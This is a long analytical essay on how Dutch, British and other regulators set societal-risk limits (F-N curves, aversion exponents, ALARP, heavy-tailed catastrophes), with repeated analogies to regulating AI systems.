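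Enforcement is difficult partly because a site's societal risk can rise without any change at the site. If a council approves 500 new homes next to a fuel depot, the depot's F-N curve goes up. *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, HSE's summary of responses to its 2007 consultation, includes complaints from some companies that it is unfair to penalise industry for decisions by planners and developers. Even so, 91% of the 77 people and organisations who answered the question about whether operators should take societal risk into account said they should. An AI developer could raise a similar objection, since the damage from a cyberattack depends partly on how well hospitals and power companies protect their own networks.

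### One plant under both limits

The table compares the invented plant's curve with the Dutch line and with a line drawn through the British point at HSE's slope of −1. The plant's three accidents would kill 2, 20 and 200 people.

| Deaths (N) | Plant's frequency of N or more deaths, per year | Dutch guide value | British limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.101 × 10⁻³ | None below 10 deaths | 5 × 10⁻³ |
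| 20 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ (the published point) |
| 200 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The plant's accident frequency is 40 times the Dutch guide value at both 20 and 200 deaths, because the frequency and the guide value both fall about a hundredfold between those points. The plant still passes the British test, since its frequency of accidents with 50 or more deaths is 1/200 of the limit.

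Most of this disagreement comes from the slopes. At any number of deaths N, the extended British line allows a frequency 10 × N times the Dutch one. The factor of 10 comes from the base points, 0.01 and 0.001, and the factor of N from the difference between α = 1 and α = 2. At 50 deaths the British limit is 500 times looser, and at 1,000 deaths it would be 10,000 times looser. The British point alone also does not cover the burst pipe, which kills only 20 people. Even if the pipe burst every year, the plant would pass at 50 deaths, although it would fail the extended line at 20.

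Crossing the two limits also meant different things. HSE considered a risk above Britain's point intolerable, while a risk above the Dutch line required an authority to explain its decision. The 500-fold difference between the limits therefore does not show that Britain cared 500 times less about industrial disasters.

The limits also lead to very different spending. To meet the Dutch guide value, the owners would have to limit pipe bursts to about one in 400,000 years and tank ruptures to one in 40 million years, unless the authority accepted a reason for falling short. Under British rules the plant is in the middle band, where ALARP applies. The withdrawn HSE guidance valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefit. With 0.0042 expected deaths a year, even a measure that prevented every accident at the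 plant would justify spending at most about £69,000 a year, including that factor of ten.

A 40-fold excess is also uncertain. Even after the teams in the ammonia exercise agreed on assumptions, their estimates for the refrigerated tank differed by a factor of 50, so one competent team could put this plant's tank far above the Dutch line while another put it just below. An AI estimate would probably be even less certain, so a regulator should not let a decision depend on which side of a line it falls.

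### What Britain uses now

In July 2024 HSE still presented *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* as the approach its inspectors take to evaluating risks. But the plan to bring societal risk into decisions about land near hazardous sites seems to have faded.

In 2009 HSE was testing methods with three planning authorities and seven major-hazard sites. O'Donnell describes how the trials compared F-N curves with sample limit lines. They also mapped expected deaths per hectare, and a figure above 0.01 a year suggested that further building was inadvisable. HSE hoped to start using the results in 2010 or 2011.

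HSE has used its current method for giving planning advice since 2002. It draws three zones around a site and sorts proposed buildings into four levels of sensitivity. For example, HSE advises against ordinary housing in the inner zone and against a large school or hospital in any of the three. The size of a new development affects the advice, but the online tool cannot account for gradual building around a site over time. Ten small housing estates could therefore each pass, even if together they put thousands of people at risk. An F-N curve for the whole site would show the increase.

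The risk integral has lasted longer in Ireland. In March 2026 the Irish regulator, HSA, proposed new land-use guidance under which it may consider HSE's 1999 version of the method in certain cases (*Cover Note Amendments to Guidance on TLUP*, 2026).

### The Dutch change of 2024

The Netherlands replaced its guide value on 1 January 2024, when the Environment and Planning Act came into force. Authorities must still take group risk into account, and the law still defines it in terms of ten or more deaths. But *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*, by the law firm Stibbe, explains that there is no longer a standard value. The law now uses "focus areas" around hazards, where people indoors may not have enough protection from a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud. For example, the explosion focus area around one common type of gas storage tank extends 160 metres. Municipalities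 can still allow homes in a focus area, but they have to consider how to protect the people inside.

The Netherlands changed its method mainly because few people understood the old one. Officials at the Dutch infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van IenW) write in briefing papers published with its *Kamerbrief aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023) that group risk led to complicated calculations only specialists could follow, and that administrators often failed to provide the justification the rules required. The engineering firm Witteveen+Bos, which helped map focus areas for about 500 establishments, calls group risk abstract in *Calculating focus areas for environmental safety* and notes that planners considered it only at the end of the process, when a design is hard to change.

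When applying the rules, authorities also left out of their risk calculations people who could move into an area under plans they had already approved, according to the *Eindrapportage Evaluatie Groepsrisico* (2010), an official evaluation. The calculated risk could therefore be too low from the start.

Focus areas are easier to understand because they appear on a map, but they give much less information about likelihood. In the design that the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving described in 2020, the boundary was the farthest distance at which an accident could kill people indoors, counting only accidents more frequent than once in a billion years. Two identical tanks would have the same focus area even if one was a hundred times more likely to explode.

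In 2023, industry, the provinces and the municipalities wanted to end each focus area where individual risk fell below one in 100 million a year, so that it covered only risks that mattered. The Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management refused. Its officials argued that planners need to know how far even a very unlikely accident could reach, because a simple change of layout can sometimes make the whole area safer. For planning purposes, they kept a limit of 1,500 metres on toxic-cloud areas, since a municipality can do little beyond that distance.

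Like the capability thresholds that AI companies use, focus areas concern what could happen more than how often it will. The Dutch case is a warning for anyone who wants to replace capability thresholds with F-N limits, because many Dutch decision-makers still found the curves too hard to use, even though the authorities had official software and decades of practice.

F-N curves remain part of Dutch practice, although the new law no longer prescribes them. An authority may calculate group risk itself or ask the applicant to do so, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet from the fire-service centre of expertise Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO. In its response to a government consultation on new risk software, the engineering consultancy Royal HaskoningDHV said it expected its profession to keep using the curves for municipal plans. Authorities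 also often look at the level of group risk when they decide whether new buildings near transport routes need extra protection, according to den Breejen's *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes* (2025), although he questions whether that is useful.

Some local rules keep the old guide value. Provincial rules in the Provinciaal blad (2023), an official gazette, use it as the reference for judging calculated group risk. In February 2024, a month after the new law began, the province of South Holland issued a guide to calculating raised group risk inside focus areas, *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2024). Municipal rules in the Gemeenteblad (2026) set the guide value at 1. If a calculation required by the province gives a higher result, the development needs a more thorough justification. The invented plant would score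 about 40 on that scale.

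## Should one large accident count for more than many small ones?

The Dutch guide value and the line that HSE drew through its single point differ most in the aversion exponent α, which was 2 in the Netherlands and 1 in Britain. A regulator who sets α above 1 is claiming that an accident's harm to society rises faster than the number of people it kills, N, in proportion to N^α.

Suppose a plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills N people and has frequency *f*. Then f ≤ C/N^α is the same as f × N^α ≤ C, so the limit line caps the plant's yearly social cost. The table shows how many separate single deaths one accident equals at different exponents. The exponent of 0.84 comes from a survey about road accidents, and HSE's risk integral uses 1.4.

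| Aversion exponent | Accident with 10 deaths | Accident with 100 deaths | Accident with 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 7 | 48 | 331 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.4 | 25 | 631 | 15,849 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

A regulator who took the exponent of 2 literally would consider one accident that kills 1,000 people as bad as a million accidents that kill one person each. Few people would defend that view, which raises the question of what the exponent is supposed to represent.

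### The case for an exponent above 1

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers noticed that people accepted everyday hazards but worried about possible catastrophes, and inferred that society was averse to large accidents. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission making this point in 1975. Public alarm also causes harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the extra driving led to more fatal crashes.

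A large accident may also count for more because it causes harms that many small ones would not. If most of a town dies, too few people may be left to run its school or look after its orphans. If 200 people with severe burns arrive at once at a hospital that can treat 20, some will die who could have been saved had they arrived in smaller groups. And a disaster may reduce the public's trust in a regulator, which makes its later advice less useful.

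These effects are real, but they are weak grounds for raising N to a power. The patients who die because the hospital is full are already in N if the analyst has estimated it properly, so an exponent would count them twice. The loss of a community depends on the share of its members who die, so 200 deaths would end a village of 250 people but not a city. Trust depends heavily on whose fault the accident was. An analyst can estimate most of these effects separately, and others can check the estimates, which is hard to do with an exponent of 1.4.

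Sometimes it is better for people to share the same fate. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of four available aircraft is defective. If they take separate aircraft, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all four die. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs at least one of them to survive.

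### What people choose in surveys

When researchers ask people to choose between risks to other people's lives, they mostly find the opposite of an aversion to large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich collected 19 results from such studies. In 13 of them, people preferred the risk with the wider spread of possible death tolls. In three they preferred the narrower spread, and the other three were mixed.

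In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

In a 1995 study of the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% said the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. When they had to divide a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it preventing large accidents.

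The exponent of 0.84 comes from Rheinberger's own 2010 survey on road accidents. Participants' answers were partly about blame, since they said afterwards that the authorities should answer for repeated small accidents, whereas they put rare large ones down to chance.

The contrary results come from studies of different people or different hazards. A study of 22 senior French officials found strong aversion to large accidents. So did a survey about nuclear power, in which people considered the number of deaths in an accident but not its probability. In a Swedish study, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. About 40% of the public administrators in that study agreed, about 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, and the rest had no preference. Officials may therefore be more averse to large accidents than the people they protect, although the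 French sample was small.

The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain result when the question described lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when it described the same programmes by the number of deaths. In a later version that gave both descriptions, 43% chose the certain result. An exponent estimated from any one of these versions would mostly reflect its wording.

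All of these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk. We can't use them to settle a case that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described. He compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. Expected deaths are 200 in both cases, but he argued that losing about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times worse than losing 200 people.

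#### Dread, blame and the number of deaths

HSE paid for three studies of whether it should spend more to prevent deaths that people particularly fear. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports the results. In the first study, 78 participants in small focus groups chose which of two causes of death they would rather see become slightly more likely. They chose first knowing only how common each cause was, and again after learning what the causes were. The study measured dread as the difference between the two sets of answers.

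People dreaded murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning. Murder and drowning usually kill one person at a time, so dread does not depend only on how many people die at once. Dread raised the value people put on preventing these deaths, but the causes were rare and people cared more about reducing their larger risks, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Chilton and colleagues therefore recommended valuing the prevention of any of these deaths the same as the prevention of a road death, at £1.38 million in 2004 prices.

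Participants in that study considered their own safety. Those in the second judged, as citizens, which deaths society should prevent, in scenarios with 10, 15, 25 or 50 deaths. They gave priority to rail passengers over car drivers, but the scenarios described the drivers as mainly to blame for their own deaths. With that difference removed in the statistical model, the value of preventing a rail death fell to 1.16 times that of preventing a death in a car, so most of the apparent special concern about train crashes was a judgement about blame.

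The third study, a literature review by the economist Michael Spackman, offers a partial explanation for the conflicting survey results. The scale of an accident may matter to people when they think as citizens, but much less when they think about their own journeys. A regulator therefore has to decide which view to act on before taking an exponent from a survey.

#### The Delft flood survey

*The Cost of Risk Aversion* (Prevaes, 2023), a master's thesis at TU Delft, used an online survey to study attitudes to floods. Participants chose between guaranteed amounts of money and gambles, and between flood insurance and the risk of a loss. They also said how much extra income they would want to live outside the protection of a dike, at yearly risks of death between one in 100 and one in 100,000.

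Each further euro of loss mattered less to them than the one before. Applied to deaths, that pattern would give an exponent below 1. But they also treated small probabilities as larger than they were, which makes rare disasters seem more important. They treated all probabilities below one in 100 as largely the same.

Prevaes used these preferences to recalculate Dutch flood standards. The permitted probabilities of flooding fell by a factor of about ten, at an extra cost of €37 per resident per year, and probability weighting had the largest effect. However, confusing one in 1,000 with one in 10,000 is a mistake, and building it into a safety standard does not make anyone better off. The survey also does not provide an exponent for accidents that kill many people, because its questions were about money and each participant's own death.

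### Equal risk and catastrophe avoidance conflict

Most people think it is fairer to spread a risk equally than to put it all on a few people. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that this preference conflicts with avoiding catastrophes.

Distributing a risk more fairly can make a worse outcome possible, even if expected deaths stay the same. Suppose one person is certain to die and another is certain to live, so exactly one will die. If a safety measure instead gives each an independent 50% chance of dying, expected deaths are still one, but there is now a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does.

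Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give a proof based on the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If people's risks are independent, the variance of the number of deaths is the sum of p(1 − p) over everyone at risk. Moving a small amount of risk δ from a person with probability p₁ to a person with a lower probability p₂ changes the variance by

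2δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ)

This is positive as long as the person who started at higher risk does not end up at lower risk than the other. Every such step towards equality therefore widens the spread of possible death tolls.

Keller and Sarin tested this trade-off with a story about 100 islanders and a limited supply of serum. An equal dose for everyone would leave each islander with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with a 15% chance. Both options have ten expected deaths, but 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

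Rheinberger and Treich read too much into this result when they count it as evidence that people accept catastrophes. The standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small for anyone to notice. Participants were choosing the option they thought was fairer. When asked which one that was, they gave answers that matched their choices almost perfectly.

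An earlier experiment had found the opposite. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain, or for each of the 100 to face an independent one-in-100 chance of death. Of 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the shared risk.

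Keeney's result depends on the risks being independent. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, each has a 50% chance of dying and exactly one will die, so the risk is fair and the distribution of deaths is the least catastrophic possible. If the coin decides whether both live or both die, the risk is just as fair, but the number of deaths varies as much as it can. Bernard and colleagues show that, for two people whose individual risks stay the same, more correlation always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. A shared AI model, like the one that set drug doses in 400 hospitals, adds this kind of correlation.

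The exponent can't account for fairness. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, argues that judging a risk also requires asking who imposes it, who benefits and whether the people exposed have agreed to it. A fraud victim who never used the model has a complaint that a reckless user does not, and this is true whether there is one victim or a thousand. It makes more sense to report who bears a risk alongside expected deaths than to adjust the exponent.

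### How a limit line can pass the more dangerous plant

A limit line may lead to poor decisions even when the regulator is sure about the exponent. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that such lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent results.

Whether a plant meets a limit line depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Suppose a plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. Under the Dutch guide value, 10⁻³/N², the limit at 100 deaths is 10⁻⁷ a year, so the plant fails by 10%.

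Plant B can have accidents of every size from 10 to 1,000 deaths, and its curve runs at 0.9 of the limit throughout that range. It passes. Its expected deaths are the area under its curve, which is a rectangle up to 10 deaths and a falling curve after that:

(10 × 9 × 10⁻⁶) + 9 × 10⁻⁴ × (1/10 − 1/1,000) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁴

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest frequency as a share of the limit | 1.1 | 0.9 |
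| Result | Fails | Passes |
| Expected deaths a year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Frequency × deaths², summed over accidents | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 9.2 × 10⁻³ |

Plant B has about 16 times the expected deaths of Plant A, the plant that fails. Aversion to large accidents can't explain the result, because B is still about eight times worse when the deaths in each accident are squared, and at least eight times worse whatever power they are raised to.

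The inconsistency appears when a regulator judges two systems together. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) uses a limit line of 1/N. One system has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and another has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Each is exactly at its limit. If the regulator combines the systems and adds their limits, the new limit is 2/N. Accidents with 10 or more deaths then have a combined frequency of 0.11 a year, which is 55% of the limit of 0.2, so the owner could almost double every accident frequency and still pass.

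If the regulator instead applies the original line of 1/N to the pair, the pair fails because its frequency of 0.11 exceeds the limit of 0.1. The decision then depends on whether the same equipment is described as one system or two. An AI company could face that choice with every release, since it can present a chatbot and a coding agent built on one model as one product or two.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. An analyst multiplies the frequency of each accident by its disutility, such as N^α, and adds the results. Every accident counts towards the total, and the total for two systems is the sum of their separate totals. HSE's risk integral is one such total.

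Their method still needs an exponent, and a high one magnifies the effect of errors in the least certain frequencies. The hundredfold error in the storage tank's frequency raised the first invented plant's expected deaths about sixfold. If deaths were squared, the same error would raise the plant's total 48-fold, and the rarest accidents would determine almost the whole result.

Limit lines are defensible as a simple first check. An inspector can easily see whether a curve crosses the line and at what number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich describe a two-step procedure in which regulators first discard the options that exceed a limit and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. They object that the limits have little basis in theory, but a rough check doesn't need much theory if a fuller analysis follows.

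In a first check, passing plant B is a more serious mistake than failing plant A. Failing plant A leads to some unnecessary analysis, or at worst to money spent on a fairly small risk, whereas passing plant B may mean that nobody looks at it again. A regulator that uses a limit line should therefore also set a limit on expected deaths, which would catch plant B, and should not treat a pass as proof that a risk is low.

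### Accidents as signals

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected any formula that depends only on the number of deaths, N. They argued that an accident matters partly because it is a signal of future trouble. An accident that leads people to believe further accidents are more likely or more serious than they had thought can have enormous consequences, even if it does little direct harm.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to expensive new safety requirements for reactors across the United States. An accident can also change how people in other countries judge the risk. Rheinberger and Treich cite a study that found that people living near a nuclear plant in China thought an accident at that plant was much more likely after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. A bus crash that kills 30 people usually has no such effect, because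 people already know how often buses crash.

A single accident can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose a new kind of AI system could cause accidents that kill 100 people on average. Experts think there is a 90% chance that such accidents happen about once in 1,000 years, and a 10% chance that they happen about once in ten years. The average frequency is 0.011 a year, or about 1.1 expected deaths a year. If an accident then happens in the first year, the experts' probability for the higher frequency should rise from 10% to about 91%, because an accident that year is about a hundred times more likely at the higher frequency than at the lower one. The average frequency rises to about 0.09 a year, and expected deaths rise to about nine a year.

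The first accident would change our estimate of the risk just as much if it killed only two people, as long as the next could still kill 100. The number of deaths in a first serious AI accident may therefore be a poor guide to its importance. It matters more whether the cause was new and whether other systems share it. A fault in one hospital's settings is little evidence of danger at other hospitals, but a fault in a model that thousands of companies use is strong evidence of danger at the others, even if it has killed only one person so far.

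A near miss can be as strong a signal as an accident, but N^α gives it no weight because N is zero and α is positive. If a model came close to shutting down a power grid and an engineer stopped it by luck, an F-N curve of past events would omit the incident. The analyst should still raise the estimated frequency of blackouts, which would raise the F-N curve for the coming year.

Public reaction to an accident should count as part of its harm only when it is excessive, though, as when hospitals switch off a diagnostic tool that was saving lives. If the accident reveals a real danger, the rules that follow may prevent more harm than they cause. If regulators scored accidents by the alarm they caused, companies would also have an incentive to hide them, since that would be the easiest way to lower the score. The experts in the example above would then leave their estimate at 1.1 deaths a year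 when it should be nine, because they wouldn't know about the accident.

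## Extending the limits to millions of deaths

Dutch and British regulators wrote their limits for accidents that kill tens or hundreds of people. Some of the AI disasters that people worry about most would kill millions, or everyone. Any number of deaths N can go into the formula for a limit line, so we can calculate what the existing lines would allow for such disasters. The table uses the Dutch guide value, 10⁻³/N², and the neutral line through the British point, 0.01/N.

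| Deaths (N) | Dutch line, per year | British line, per year | British limit ÷ Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 10 million |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 82 billion |

The Dutch line allows an accident with a million deaths once in 10¹⁵ years, about 70,000 times the age of the universe. The British line allows one every 100 million years. Nearly all of this gap comes from the difference in slope, so the limit for a global disaster depends almost entirely on the aversion exponent α, and researchers have not settled its value through surveys or theory.

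Neither slope gives a convincing value for extinction. With α = 2, the death of everyone alive counts as much as 6.7 × 10¹⁹ separate deaths, more than 500 million times the number of people who have ever lived. With α = 1, it counts as 8.2 billion deaths, which leaves out the loss of all later generations.

### Where existing limits stop

Several regulators end or flatten their limit lines at 1,000 deaths or fewer. Hong Kong has nearly 7,000 people per square kilometre, so an accident at a badly placed gas depot could kill thousands. Hong Kong's limit line drops vertically at 1,000 deaths, to a frequency of one in a billion a year. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020) reports that officials regard anything rarer than that as effectively non-credible. The drop keeps hazardous sites away from crowded districts. For example, the government moved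 an explosives depot from an island near the city to caverns in a remote bay, where an explosion would kill fewer people. A company can't limit deaths from an AI model this way, because it can't move the model away from its users.

Australian dam engineers flattened their limit line instead. *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), by the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many federal dams in the western United States, gives their reasons. They considered the flat part the lowest risk that anyone could realistically assure with current knowledge and estimation methods. Many old dams could not reach modern standards and would otherwise have had to be abandoned. The dam safety committee in New South Wales added that it had little confidence in any estimate below one in 100,000 a year.

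The Bureau of Reclamation flattened its own line at one in a million a year. In 2022 it justified this mainly by cost, because without the flat part, money might be spent on dams that were already very unlikely to fail instead of on dams that were much more dangerous and easier to fix. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016), which cover privately owned hydropower dams, set no line for failures that could kill 1,000 people or more and have a probability below one in a million a year. The regulator instead reviews the dam's benefits and risks case by case.

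| Rule | Where the sloping line ends | Beyond that point |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | 1,000 deaths | One in a billion a year |
| Australia, existing dams, 1994 | 1,000 deaths | Flat at one in a million a year |
| Australia, existing dams, 2003 | 100 deaths | Flat at one in 100,000 a year |
| FERC, 2016 | 1,000 deaths | Case-by-case review below one in a million a year |
| Bureau of Reclamation, 2022 | 1,000 deaths | Flat at one in a million a year |

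The engineers flattened these lines because of what they could demonstrate and afford, not because they thought 100,000 deaths were no worse than 1,000. A flat line is harmless for a dam because only a limited number of people live in the valley below. A limit of one in a million a year, extended to the whole world, would allow 8,200 expected deaths a year.

### Why nobody can demonstrate a risk of 10⁻¹⁵

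Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is about a thousand times the report's figure.

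A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even in hospitals, where mistakes can kill, 1 to 2% of drug administrations have the wrong dose. Ord and colleagues suggest checking three parts of an argument separately: the theory, the model built from it and the calculations. An asteroid forecast, for example, may use the right theory of gravity but leave a planet out of the model or contain an arithmetic error.

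An analyst whose argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed can show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵ only by also showing that the chance of disaster is below 10⁻¹² if the argument is wrong. Independent arguments help, because if five of them each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 10⁻¹⁵. But truly independent arguments are rare, because different teams often rely on the same theory and data.

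*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. An error in the reasoning is far more likely than that. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a paper on another collider, likewise argues that even a one-in-a-million probability of error is far from negligible when the possible result is a global catastrophe.

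A risk can still be below one in a million if P(X | not A), the probability of disaster when the safety argument is wrong, is tiny. For example, a mistake in a proof that toasters cannot destroy the world would not make toasters dangerous. This probability may be much larger for a capable AI model. If a company argues that a dangerous model is safe because of its safeguards, the model is still dangerous when those safeguards fail.

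An analyst who can't support a very low probability estimate may be tempted to leave the scenario out. An environmental report for an aviation fuel depot in Hong Kong identified the sudden loss of a tank's entire contents as a hazard, but did not calculate the risk because such a loss seemed extremely unlikely. As Hung and Lee recount, the owner of a nearby steel mill challenged the approval. Two lower courts rejected the challenge, but in 2006 the Court of Final Appeal quashed the depot's permit.

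### When the largest events cause most of the deaths

How quickly large events become rarer is a separate question from how strongly a regulator objects to them. For many hazards the upper part of the F-N curve roughly follows

F(N) = K / N^b

where K is a constant and b is the tail exponent. A small b means that the frequency falls slowly as the number of deaths rises, which statisticians call a heavy tail.

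Expected deaths equal the area under the curve, which is finite if b is above 1. If b is 1, each tenfold increase in deaths adds the same area, and if b is below 1, each adds more than the last. With b at 1 or below, expected deaths are therefore infinite unless the size of the population caps them.

The table shows expected deaths per year from a hypothetical hazard that kills 1,000 or more people once in ten years, for different tail exponents and caps on deaths per event.

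| Tail exponent (b) | Cap of 1 million deaths | Cap of 100 million | Cap of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 790 | 1,250 | 1,690 |
| 0.5 | 6,200 | 63,000 | 573,000 |

With an exponent of 0.5 and the highest cap, events that kill 100 million people or more account for about 94% of expected deaths, although they happen only once in about 3,200 years. An analyst who averaged a century of records would probably miss nearly all of the risk. The bottom right figure is also unreliable as a forecast, because the same curve implies an event that kills everyone about once in 29,000 years, and our species is roughly 300,000 years old. The curve must therefore bend downwards at some point, but the data don't show where.

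Pandemics and wars may have tails this heavy. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb's 2020 paper *Tail risk of contagious diseases* studied 72 epidemics going back to ancient Athens and estimated a tail exponent below 1, which implies an infinite average. They dealt with this by capping deaths at the world's population. Álvaro Corral replied that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average even without a cap, fits the data equally well. Aaron Clauset's 2018 analysis of wars between states since 1823 gives a tail exponent of about 0.5. Because there are so few very large events, small changes to the historical death tolls or to the choice of curve can greatly change the average.

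A heavy-tailed hazard can also stay below a limit line at small death tolls and cross it at larger ones. If the hazard's tail exponent b is smaller than the line's α, its curve falls more slowly than the line and must eventually cross it, unless the number of deaths reaches its cap first. Suppose b = 0.5 and the hazard's frequency at 1,000 deaths is a hundredth of the limit on the British line. The curve will still cross the line at 10 million deaths, though a regulator who checked only up to 1,000 deaths would have found the hazard well within the limit.

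An engineered outbreak, like a natural one, could have a heavy tail because each infected person can infect others. There is less reason to expect a heavy tail from an AI model that gives bad medical advice, because harm to one patient does not spread to the next. An analyst should therefore estimate the tail separately for each kind of AI harm.

### Earlier limits for global disasters

Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists had to consider the chance that it would destroy the world. The writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) could find no calculation that would have produced such a figure. In the original analysis, physicists had argued that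 a runaway reaction was physically unreasonable, without giving a probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up.

Kent was writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, which some people feared might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Natural collisions in space should also make such particles, so physicists used the survival of the Moon and stars to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One team's main bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten-year life, and the team called this level of risk safe. Kent multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone was not reassuring. However,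 the true risk may have been lower than the bound, or even zero.

To find an acceptable limit, Kent started from British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of serious harm to the most exposed group below one in a million a year. He assumed that an accident would kill about five of them and scaled the limit neutrally:

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

He concluded that the acceptable risk of killing everyone must be far below this. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

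Kent's limit is about a thousand times stricter than the extended British line because the two have different starting points, though both are neutral about size. Kent started from the nuclear waste policy, which protects each individual in a group of anywhere from a few people to a few hundred, and assumed five deaths. If he had assumed 300, his limit would have been 60 times looser. A rule about individual risk doesn't specify a number of deaths, so anyone converting it into a limit on societal risk has to assume one.

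*Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) derives a similarly strict limit by a different method, quantifying three duties to future generations: to treat them fairly, to let humanity complete its unfinished business and to keep their options open. Each duty gives an acceptable extinction risk of 10⁻²⁰ or less. Like Kent's figures, this limit may reasonably express how much is at stake, but nobody could verify that an activity meets it.

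Kent considered the objections that his limit ignores the benefits of an experiment, including the small chance of a discovery that saves many lives, and that it might make progress impossible if applied to everything people do. He replied that nobody had shown it would make progress impossible, and that more theoretical work and cautious early experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the risk from RHIC. His reply suggests a more practical rule than a fixed limit, which safety regulators already use under the name ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under this rule, a catastrophic risk should be reduced as long as doing so takes a reasonable amount of money and effort.

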